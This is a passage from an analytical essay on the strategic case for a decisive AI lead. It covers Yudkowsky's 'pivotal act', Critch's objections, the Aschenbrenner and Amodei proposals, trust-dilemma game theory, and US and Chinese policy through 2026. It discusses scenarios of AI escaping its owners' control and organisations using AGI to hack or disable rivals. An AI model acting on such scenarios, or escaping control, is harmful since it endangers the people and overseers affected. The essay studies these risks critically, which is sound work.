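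### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans because he assumed it would also be more moral. He soon decided this assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that somebody would need to perform a pivotal act. He assumed that a powerful enough artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work, would kill everyone if nobody had aligned it. He wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The necessary chips (GPUs) are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so weaker and weaker groups would reach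 the same point. If the strongest developers all held back, they would only delay this.

It also would not help for one careful developer to build something weak and safe. A sponge is very safe, Yudkowsky pointed out, but building one does not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. The developers who first controlled an AGI would therefore have to use it to stop everyone else from doing so.

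He meant his usual example, burning all the world's GPUs, as a "mild overestimate" of the power such an act would take. He expected every realistic pivotal act to remain too politically unacceptable to discuss openly, so he chose one he could honestly disown. In another of his examples, which destroys nothing, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, giving them centuries to solve alignment before anyone else catches up.

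Yudkowsky also argued that no weak pivotal act exists. He reasoned that if people could perform such an act with a weak AI, they could probably do it today without one. An AI that can do what people cannot, despite resistance from other powerful groups, is dangerous because of that ability. Its makers would have to align it correctly on the first serious attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

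He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out the task as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 percent. In the earlier inequality, his *C*-later is human extinction and his *p* is close to 1, so almost any act with some chance of working passes the test. The officers who thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable reasoned the same way, and both arguments are equally sensitive to *p*. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent would find most of the same acts indefensible.

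Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* does not specify who would act, beyond whoever has the AGI, which in practice meant a company or a research group. Readers objected that the nearest government would seize the system as soon as it noticed what was happening. Yudkowsky replied that burning GPUs was never a realistic plan, but a realistic act would probably attract the same attention.

By then MIRI had little hope of building such an AI itself. It had started an ambitious programme of alignment research in 2017 and conceded at the end of 2020 that this had largely failed. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, MIRI had until recently thought a technical solution more likely than an international agreement to halt the technology. In 2023 it became less hopeful about a technical solution and found officials and the public much more willing to listen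 than it had expected. It made policy and communication its priorities, although Bourgon still thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed.

Yudkowsky's public argument changed in the same way. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which governments would enforce with airstrikes on data centres if necessary. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* noted that the threat would extend to countries that had never signed. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, repeated the call for a global shutdown in a book, which The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* describes. That November MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and acknowledged that under it the United States would give up its lead.

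Yudkowsky still believes that somebody has to stop everyone from building superintelligence. He once relied on an AI to do this, but he doubts anyone can control one and now wants governments to do it by treaty. Enforcing the treaty could mean striking a data centre because of what its owners may build, which would be preventive force under the definitions used here. His treaty therefore depends on the threat of war, as the Baruch Plan did.

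### A lead to bargain with

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. Amodei's coalition would make a similar offer, starting with friendlier countries.

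The promise is hard to make credible. If the United States could disable China's armed forces at little risk to itself, it could also break its word at little risk, and Chinese leaders would know this. If the American lead were smaller, the United States would have more reason to keep its word, but China would have less reason to accept a deal. Both sides might prefer a deal at some size of lead, but neither could easily tell when the lead had reached that size.

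Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear precedent, in which the United States led, offered help with peaceful uses of the atom and obtained a non-proliferation regime. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". The dates do not fit this account well. The United States failed to get the Baruch Plan adopted in 1946, when it had a nuclear monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts, and by then each could destroy the other. American power helped bring smaller countries into the treaty, but the United States had not first won its race with the Soviet Union.

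Others want a deal before anyone gains a decisive lead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly, under a "verified slowdown". In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, calls it the least bad plan he knows of.

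| Proposal | Who would act | Purpose of the lead | What rivals would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied lead (Aschenbrenner, Amodei) | The United States and other democracies | Military superiority, and time for safety work | Exclusion from the best chips, then a much stronger opponent |
| Pivotal act (Yudkowsky in 2022) | Whoever first controls a powerful AI | To stop all other dangerous projects | The loss of their projects, friendly or hostile |
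| Bargaining from strength (Aschenbrenner, Amodei) | The United States and its allies | To trade for limits on AI | An offer that is costly to refuse |
| Agreement without a winner (MIRI since 2023, AI Futures Project) | The United States and China together | None | The same limits as everyone else |

### From faster research to dominance

A decisive lead requires four conditions, all of which are disputed: AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage grows as a result, that advantage turns into military power, and that power can defeat nuclear retaliation.

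Few people who follow the field doubt that AI can do part of the work of AI research. They disagree about how much it can speed up the whole process, since researchers also need computing power for experiments, and new chips and power stations take years to build. According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents reply that AI could also design better chips and speed up their production.

A little arithmetic shows how faster research could widen a gap. Suppose the follower reaches every level of ability *L* months after the leader, and ability doubles every *D* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

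2^(*L*/*D*).

A fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead is about 41 percent more capable than its rival. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes the developer 64 times as capable.

By the same formula, the advantage may not last. When progress slows again, because energy is short or the easy discoveries have run out, the factor shrinks and the follower reaches the leader's level six months later. To keep its position, the leader would have to hold the follower back before then. Theft would also reduce the advantage by shortening the lag, *L*. Aschenbrenner thought that in 2024 Chinese spies could take what they wanted from American laboratories. If so, *L* was close to zero regardless of the state of the research.

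Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence improved military power gradually, other states would build their own and keep up. A state might also gain more by spreading somewhat less advanced AI through its whole economy than by inventing the best system, as happened with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution.

Military power requires weapons as well as designs, and soldiers or machines that can use them. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had spent years buying equipment and training with it. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that better technology let the coalition win with so few losses only because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories would speed up production, and that hacking alone might shut down an opponent's forces before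 the factories existed.

His example is also a poor guide to what follows a victory. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after the 100-hour war, and the United States invaded Iraq twelve years later. In Afghanistan it had overwhelming technical superiority for twenty years and still left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. Most wars are limited, and governments lose them because they are unwilling to do what winning would require. A superintelligence might reduce what winning requires, but the leader would still need to know what it wanted from the countries it defeated.

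Nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that millions of tiny drones could sabotage them, and that factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. Katzke and Futerman agree that a decisive advantage would require something like this, but they assume it is possible without arguing for it.

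The attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 500 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of neutralising each one, independently of the others. The chance of neutralising all 500 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or less than 1 percent. At 99.9 percent reliability it rises to about 61 percent, leaving a 39 percent chance that at least one survives. In practice the chances would not be independent. Warheads share submarines and communications, so a single cyberattack might disable nearly all of them or nearly none. But the attacker could not rehearse the operation against the real target, and a rival that expected the attack could add warheads or prepare to launch at the first warning. In 1950 *Time* raised a simpler version of this objection to Anderson's plan.

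Each step also depends on the one before. If each of the four had a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance. An advocate could fairly answer that a 24 percent chance of domination by China is reason enough to stay ahead. But that chance is a much weaker reason to provoke a nuclear-armed country.

### Critch on trust between developers

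Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) describes how an organisation might use its AGI against its competitors. The organisation could destroy their data by hacking, send tiny robots to break their hardware, run mass media campaigns to shut them down by legal means, or demonstrate one of these powers and threaten to use it.

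Critch argued that such an organisation would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would start to suspect one another as the team grew. If it did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could interfere. Employees who left would take the plan with them, and competing developers who heard about it would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would race harder and take more risks. In 1954, the National Security Council's planners had a similar worry about Soviet fears of an American attack.

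Critch accepted much of the case for a pivotal act. He agreed that an unaligned AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build it. He even wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, but he did not think AI developers should own them. He argued that long before a company had an AGI, it would have surprising capabilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

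In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch sketched how several states and companies might share the work. They would make the internet far more secure and install devices around the world that could disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. One agency would design the devices and others would install them, so that no single group carried out the plan alone.

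Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. In response to Critch's first essay, he said that governments would never manage anything of the kind, and challenged Critch to start with something easier, such as a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Another defender of pivotal acts argued that even a 10 percent chance of needing one would make it unwise to treat everyone who prepared for it as a villain.

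Critch seems right about the effect on trust, since a private plan to disable one's competitors is threatening whatever its motive. Yudkowsky seems right that Critch's alternative would need coercion too, and Critch did not claim it would succeed. Within two years MIRI was working for an international agreement, which suggests it had come to consider the political route less hopeless than Yudkowsky did in 2022. A reader of *Pivotal acts means something specific* complained that the term encourages people to look for heroic actions when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

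### An AI that nobody controls

In October 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark argued against Amodei's coalition strategy, which Amodei and the RAND Corporation called an "entente". He noted that it was gaining support among people in national security and AI safety. Tegmark argued that the democracies could not win a race to AGI because nobody knew how to control it, so whichever country built it first would hand power to a machine. He recommended building AI tools that people could control and stopping short of AGI. He thought the United States and China could each ban uncontrollable systems at home out of self-interest, then press other countries to do the same.

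Amodei devoted a good part of his 2026 essay to the danger that developers could lose control of AI. He thinks the technology cannot be stopped altogether, because authoritarian states would continue even if every company in the democracies gave up. In his view, denying those states chips for a few years would instead give the democracies time to be careful. Tegmark has described this disagreement as a split within the AI safety community between people who want their own side to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want anyone to race.

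The argument that a lead provides time for safety work depends on the leader being willing to slow down once it is ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead assumes that politicians and companies will give up part of a military advantage because their engineers are worried. They might, but the United States did not slow its missile programme when the missile gap turned out not to exist.

Katzke and Futerman grant what those who want to race assume, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want to survive. They argue that anyone who believes this should not race. They do not say whether superintelligence is coming or how likely people are to lose control of it.

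A rival that believed the case for seeking a decisive lead would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The exceptions are a rival that has not noticed what is at stake, one that does not know about the project, and one that expects to win the race. Katzke and Futerman think that the first exception contradicts that case's assumptions, that a project of this scale would be almost impossible to keep secret, and that if a rival has good hopes of winning, the race is close and the United States might lose it.

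A technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when theorists think loss of control is most likely. Even an obedient system would give enormous power to the few people who commanded it, so a government that built one quickly and in secret to protect its country's democracy might destroy that democracy instead.

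They conclude that states face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 6, racing against each other 3, and holding back while the other races 0. If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

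10*r* > 6*r* + 3(1 − *r*),

which means when *r* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Inspections that raised each side's confidence above that level would be enough to keep both from racing. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, restraint would never be the better choice and inspections alone would not help. The disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is largely about this one number, the value of winning alone.

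Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that in a close race a country could break out of the agreement too easily, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. This may be the weakest part of their case, because companies train and run ordinary AI products in the same kinds of data centre, and satellites cannot detect a better algorithm.

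Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to people who accept all its assumptions. An American official who wants better AI than China's, but does not expect it to defeat China's nuclear forces, is not in the trap they describe. They agree, and say that this more modest aim was still the dominant one in American politics at the end of 2024. Amodei is harder to classify, because he writes of military superiority and a durable advantage but presents his plan mainly as a bargain that other countries would come to accept.

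### Whose security?

Critics who study international relations say that advocates of an American lead confuse national security with international security. A policy that makes one country safer can make the world more dangerous and eventually endanger that country too. Other states tend to arm and form alliances against a state that seems about to dominate them, and a larger lead gives them more reason to do so. Allies may also become afraid if the United States grows so powerful that it no longer needs them.

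These critics also doubt that dominance would let the United States set the rules for AI. The country had no serious military rival in the 1990s, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. If persuasion also failed with AI, the leader would have to resort to threats, and a policy meant to make AI safe would depend on permanent readiness for war.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the alternative to American dominance may be Chinese dominance, which the critics would like even less. That is a good answer if somebody is bound to dominate, but the critics think it more likely that several countries could have advanced AI without any of them being able to disarm the others. They reason that a follower with systems slightly short of superintelligence might still be able to defend itself and catch up.

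### The nuclear advocates and their successors

Russell and Aschenbrenner both believed that a hostile dictatorship would soon have a terrible new power, that the democracies could set the terms only while they were ahead, and that agreements between equals would not hold. But the United States already had the bomb when Russell wrote, and he wanted it to use that advantage before losing it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to gain a far larger advantage than it has, and they say less than Russell did about what it should do if its rivals refuse the terms.

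Moving first with AI would not have to mean war. An AI that quietly disabled every rival data centre might kill nobody, so Eisenhower's objection about ruined cities would not apply. A country whose data centres were disabled could still treat this as an act of war, particularly if it suspected that its missiles would be disabled next.

The actor might also be a company rather than a state. In 2022 Critch was relieved to find that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts. His relief shows how much depended on the opinions of a few companies. People at a company with a sufficiently powerful AI might need to persuade only one another, whereas officers who wanted a preventive war had to persuade Truman or Eisenhower, who controlled the bombs.

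## How far the AI argument has reached governments and armed forces

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and communications (Compton 2026: *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By mid-November the Pentagon had renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. It said the office's mission would stay the same and existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

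The American government now uses "super intelligence", Bostrom's word for AI far beyond human ability, to mean AI of any kind. It had not yet defined the term when it adopted it, and Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) wrote in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Anyone who counted its uses in official papers from late 2026 would therefore greatly overestimate how many officials had accepted Bostrom's argument.

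Older phrases cause the same problem. Armed forces talked about "decisive advantage" long before AI, and pilots had "situational awareness" decades before Aschenbrenner used the phrase as a title. It is more useful to ask which of three claims an official is making. The power claim is that AI matters to a country's military and economic strength. The leadership claim is that one's own country should be ahead. The decisive-lead claim is that whoever first builds superhuman AI could dominate everyone else permanently, so the country must get there first or stop its rivals. Only the decisive-lead claim is an argument for acting first, since people have made the other two about steel, oil and microchips.

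### Leadership as policy

Keeping a lead in AI has been American policy under two presidents. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the government restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. In January 2025 Donald Trump made it policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and in July his advisers published an AI Action Plan. Its three pillars were faster innovation, American infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later national security memorandum. The *AI Action Plan* said that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

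In the National Security Strategy of late 2025, the Trump administration named AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. That treats AI as a very important industry, but hardly as something that would settle the rivalry with China by itself. Trump returned to AI dominance in June 2026 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which also dealt with cyber defence.

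At least one senior official rejected the decisive-lead claim outright. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that people who feared a rapid take-off had expected the best model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were instead reaching similar levels of performance. Sacks measured success largely by how much of the world used American chips and models.

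That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was much more powerful than the chips the company had previously been allowed to export there. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would have had a strong reason to refuse. Supporters argued that the sale would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which makes much more sense in a long commercial contest than in a short race for permanent control. Like the small atomic stockpile of 1947, the decision is some evidence of what leaders believed, though money may also explain it.

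### The Pentagon's race

Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon, now titled the Department of War, signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and told commanders that "speed wins". It ordered seven projects, including drone swarms, software agents to help plan battles, and AI tools for all three million of its personnel. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" would waive rules that slowed the work.

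The strategy mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, so the plan does not assume that only the United States will have them. He also expected a continuing race in which the military that adopted each new model fastest would stay ahead, whereas Aschenbrenner expects one side to win.

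Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would take "alignment" to mean making an AI pursue its developers' goals, and would conclude that Hegseth accepted some danger of losing control of it in order to win. But the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department fields new systems, so he may have meant disagreement between its offices, and nothing else in the memo makes clear which reading is right.

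The strategy also refers to a classified annex, whose contents are not publicly known. In 1954 the Advance Study Group's paper was secret too, and that year's public speeches would have given a poor idea of its contents.

Military writers have concentrated on how AI will change command. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University commentary, Annett and Giordano treat Hegseth's programme as a shift in who holds decision-making authority, which is a version of the power claim. No serving American general seems to have argued publicly for disabling China's AI before it catches up, as Anderson did for Soviet bomb factories. But officers know what happened to Anderson, so their silence is weak evidence about their private views.

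### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known official call for a race to superhuman AI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 its twelve members unanimously approved the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of most other defence work.

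They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people meets the first half of this definition but not the second. An AI as able as a good engineer would be valuable, but the case for a decisive lead depends on one far more capable.

The commissioners also did not explain in the recommendation why being first would matter so much or what the United States should do after winning. The report's introduction mentions AI only once, in a list of industries that China wants to dominate. Critics called the evidence that China was racing to AGI threadbare. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made a much weaker claim than permanent dominance when he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

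Congress has not created the AGI programme that the commissioners wanted. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses government laboratories, data and computers to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, he described the country as being in a decisive race for technological leadership, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. He also invoked the Manhattan Project, as the commissioners had done a year earlier, but the Genesis Mission aims at scientific discoveries rather than AGI.

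### Options to disable a rival's AI

Two think tanks with good access to the government have gone further than any public official document. One is the Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its January 2025 memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, recommended several Manhattan-style programmes at once, including a huge computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. The memo promised that the right measures could "secure dominance for the next century".

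They also wanted the National Security Council to draw up an "AGI attack framework" that would give the president options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay AGI systems that are weaponized against the United States". Their examples were biological weapons platforms, autonomous cyberattack systems and propaganda aimed at American citizens.

The words "weaponized against" suggest self-defence, but "delay" makes most sense for a system that a rival has not finished. Attacking such a system would be preventive unless its makers were about to use it. Propaganda is also a much lower threshold than a missile launch. The Crossroads board left a similar ambiguity in 1947 when it asked Truman to reconsider what counted as aggression.

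Mahmood (2026) wrote *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* for the America First Policy Institute. Former Trump officials founded the institute in 2021, and several of its leaders joined Trump's second cabinet. Mahmood wanted the government to be able to "track, assess, and potentially disable foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities". A project would qualify because of what it could do, whatever its owners intended, which removed the ambiguity about hostile use. This is therefore the clearest proposal for preventive force in either memo, though it is one clause in a long list that mostly concerns export controls, security and testing.

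Another item resembles the Baruch Plan. Mahmood wanted foreign adversaries to prove, by technical means, that they were not using AI to threaten American lives. He set no deadline and did not say what should happen if they refused.

Mahmood warned of a "narrow window" for securing American dominance, but he also wrote that models anyone can download take only three months on average to catch up with the best ones. By the formula given earlier, a three-month lead makes the leader 19 percent more capable if AI doubles in ability every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. His argument for dominance therefore depends heavily on AI progress speeding up. He admitted that nobody knows when AI will be able to do weapons research with almost no human involvement, and thought it could take one year or ten.

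Both memos count as published arguments, because a think tank can address a memo to the president without the president reading it. The National Security Council is also not known to have turned either proposal into an official option.

### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Congress has ordered a staff study. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (Rounds, 2025), that would have required the Pentagon to set up a committee of that name by April 2026. That December Congress required a similar committee, with the same deadline but a different name, in the annual defence act (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025).

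The US deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and the second-ranking officers of the services sit on it. Congress told the committee to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop options to defend against their use of it. The committee must also write policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including ways for people to override it. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

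The law does not direct the committee to examine how the United States could use a lead to stop a rival's research. Senator Jim Banks came closer to the decisive-lead claim in a March 2026 letter to Hegseth, which Banks's office included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026). He suggested that the committee examine whether AI could become so good at AI research that each advance would speed up the next, and whether this could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other." He also asked whether Chinese leaders were aiming for this and how the United States would detect it.

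Bostrom and Aschenbrenner rely on this step in the argument most, and Senator Banks had now put it to the head of the Pentagon. But he put it as a question, and wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow. When he raised sabotage, he asked how China might use it against American projects.

Others in Congress want the Pentagon to do more about AGI. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, lists several proposals in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), including adding China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military and making the threat from AGI part of its AI chief's job. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The initiative would include war games on how AGI might threaten the United States or "create strategic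 opportunities" for it, and the Pentagon would use the findings in its contingency and campaign plans. The Pentagon would also assess the value of building AGI itself in a single, highly secure project.

Harrigan's amendment would have revived the commission's idea as a question for military staff to consider, and the amendment's planning provisions go further than anything in the 2025 law. But it was one member's proposal and did not call for an attack on Chinese laboratories.

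### What China's government has written

Chinese official documents also contain the claims about power and leadership. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to build a "first-mover advantage". The plan is mostly about industry, education and research, although that phrase resembles the language of papers on decisive leads. Chinese military writers describe future war as "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be used throughout command, intelligence and drones. In August 2025 the government set targets for spreading AI through the whole economy, including 70 percent adoption of some kinds of AI product by 2027.

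The closest Chinese counterpart to the commission's proposal came earlier, in March 2023. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged China to pursue AGI with the determination of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave it nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. He made the proposal as a member of a national advisory body, so it reached people near the leadership. He was asking for a national research effort, and he compared it to a programme in which China was catching up with existing nuclear powers.

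The Special Competitive Studies Project cites Zhu's institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that China has national programmes to achieve AGI. This is fair evidence of ambition, but it reveals little about what Chinese leaders would do with AGI, and the missile gap is a warning against guessing.

Chinese leaders have taken a different position in public. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies. A government that is behind in AI has good reason to say this whatever it plans. The Chinese military's internal studies and the leadership's discussions are secret, and no archive will open soon. Banks asked Hegseth how Chinese officials think about AGI, which suggests that even a senator on the Armed Services Committee did not know.

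### How the argument travelled

Rivalry with China was enough to convince American officials that their country should lead in AI, without any persuasion from AI theorists. They had said the same about 5G networks and chips. But the claim that a lead could be decisive relies on the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, which came from mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers. No older military theory contains this idea, whereas airmen could find most of Anderson's argument in Douhet. When Banks asks about "recursive improvement", he is using an idea that began in AI circles, even if he learned of it indirectly.

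People carried some of these ideas into government. Jason Matheny worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and later ran the American intelligence agencies' research office. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. He then worked in Biden's White House before becoming president of RAND in 2022. Ben Buchanan went from the same think tank to become Biden's special adviser on AI. After leaving office, he said that AGI would bring profound military and intelligence advantages and that the United States had to keep its lead.

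Such careers show that people were in contact, and often when. They are weaker evidence of which arguments those people brought with them. Much of Matheny's work concerned accidents, pandemics and other catastrophes, and someone who leaves an institute that studies AI risk may bring its fears about controlling AI instead of its theory of dominance. People also move the other way. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Biden's National Security Council, later took charge of national security policy at Anthropic. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, while he sat on the commission, and has since become an under secretary of state.

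The argument's path into government is easier to trace through commissioned research. While Matheny, who had a background in AI risk, ran the intelligence research office, he had Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard study AI and national security. Their 2017 report examined how the government had handled nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Allen later directed strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, where he could apply the report's findings. However, the report recommended reducing the risk of catastrophe as well as preserving American leadership.

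RAND now has a programme on the geopolitics of AGI. In February 2025 its researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out five problems that AGI might cause for national security: a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives whoever has it first a decisive advantage, a broader shift in the balance of power, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. They warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. RAND researchers have also studied preventive attack. Officials who read this work see a decisive lead presented as one possibility among several, as Wohlstetter's readers saw surprise attack presented in the 1950s.

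Essays by people at AI companies have reached politicians directly. Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* to her followers in September 2024. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which an AI race ends badly. When the interviewer asked about pausing, Vance worried that China would carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He took the scenario's warning against racing at least partly as a reason to race, although he could easily have been worried about China before he read it.

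In their memo, staff at the Special Competitive Studies Project claimed that "the next level of AGI" would arrive in 2025, citing a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by their own president, Ylli Bajraktari. They were using a company leader's forecast as the factual basis for advice to build an attack framework. The forecast may have been sincere, but Altman's company had much to gain from government support.

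Advocacy groups gave the argument a route into legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, listed the steering committee among its achievements in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, though it claims a direct part only in saving a different section of the same act. Still, the committee plainly had supporters who feared AGI and wanted the Pentagon to take it seriously for that reason. Campaigners for caution and campaigners for dominance can both support a study of AGI, and the study may then serve either purpose.

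Nuclear analogies have also helped the AI argument reach governments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds that the analogy can be useful even where AI and the bomb differ. Writers can take from it a vocabulary for strategy and warnings about policies that failed, and it makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. Politicians and company leaders already use it, as in the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project and a 2023 proposal by Altman and colleagues for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

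Several works in the review count against seeking a decisive lead. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime secrecy would leave rivals close behind, with little time for safety work, which weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead. A group led by Benjamin Boudreaux argued that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and credited mutual vulnerability for the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

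The works Hatz covered do not establish that the analogy mainly spreads restraint. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so an officer's article on winning the AI race would probably not have qualified. The scholars who study the Baruch Plan closely are also a different group from the politicians who invoke the Manhattan Project.

### Calls for limits

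The fear of losing control of AI has also reached officials. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former American officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that some officials hold this view than of how many do.

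The White House has given AI companies a formal role, whereas von Neumann had to work through advisory committees. An accord between President Trump and six leading developers accompanied his September order, and a new Super Intelligence Force is to carry it out. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations urged the force to make dialogue with China one of its priorities.

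In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on the capability of AI.

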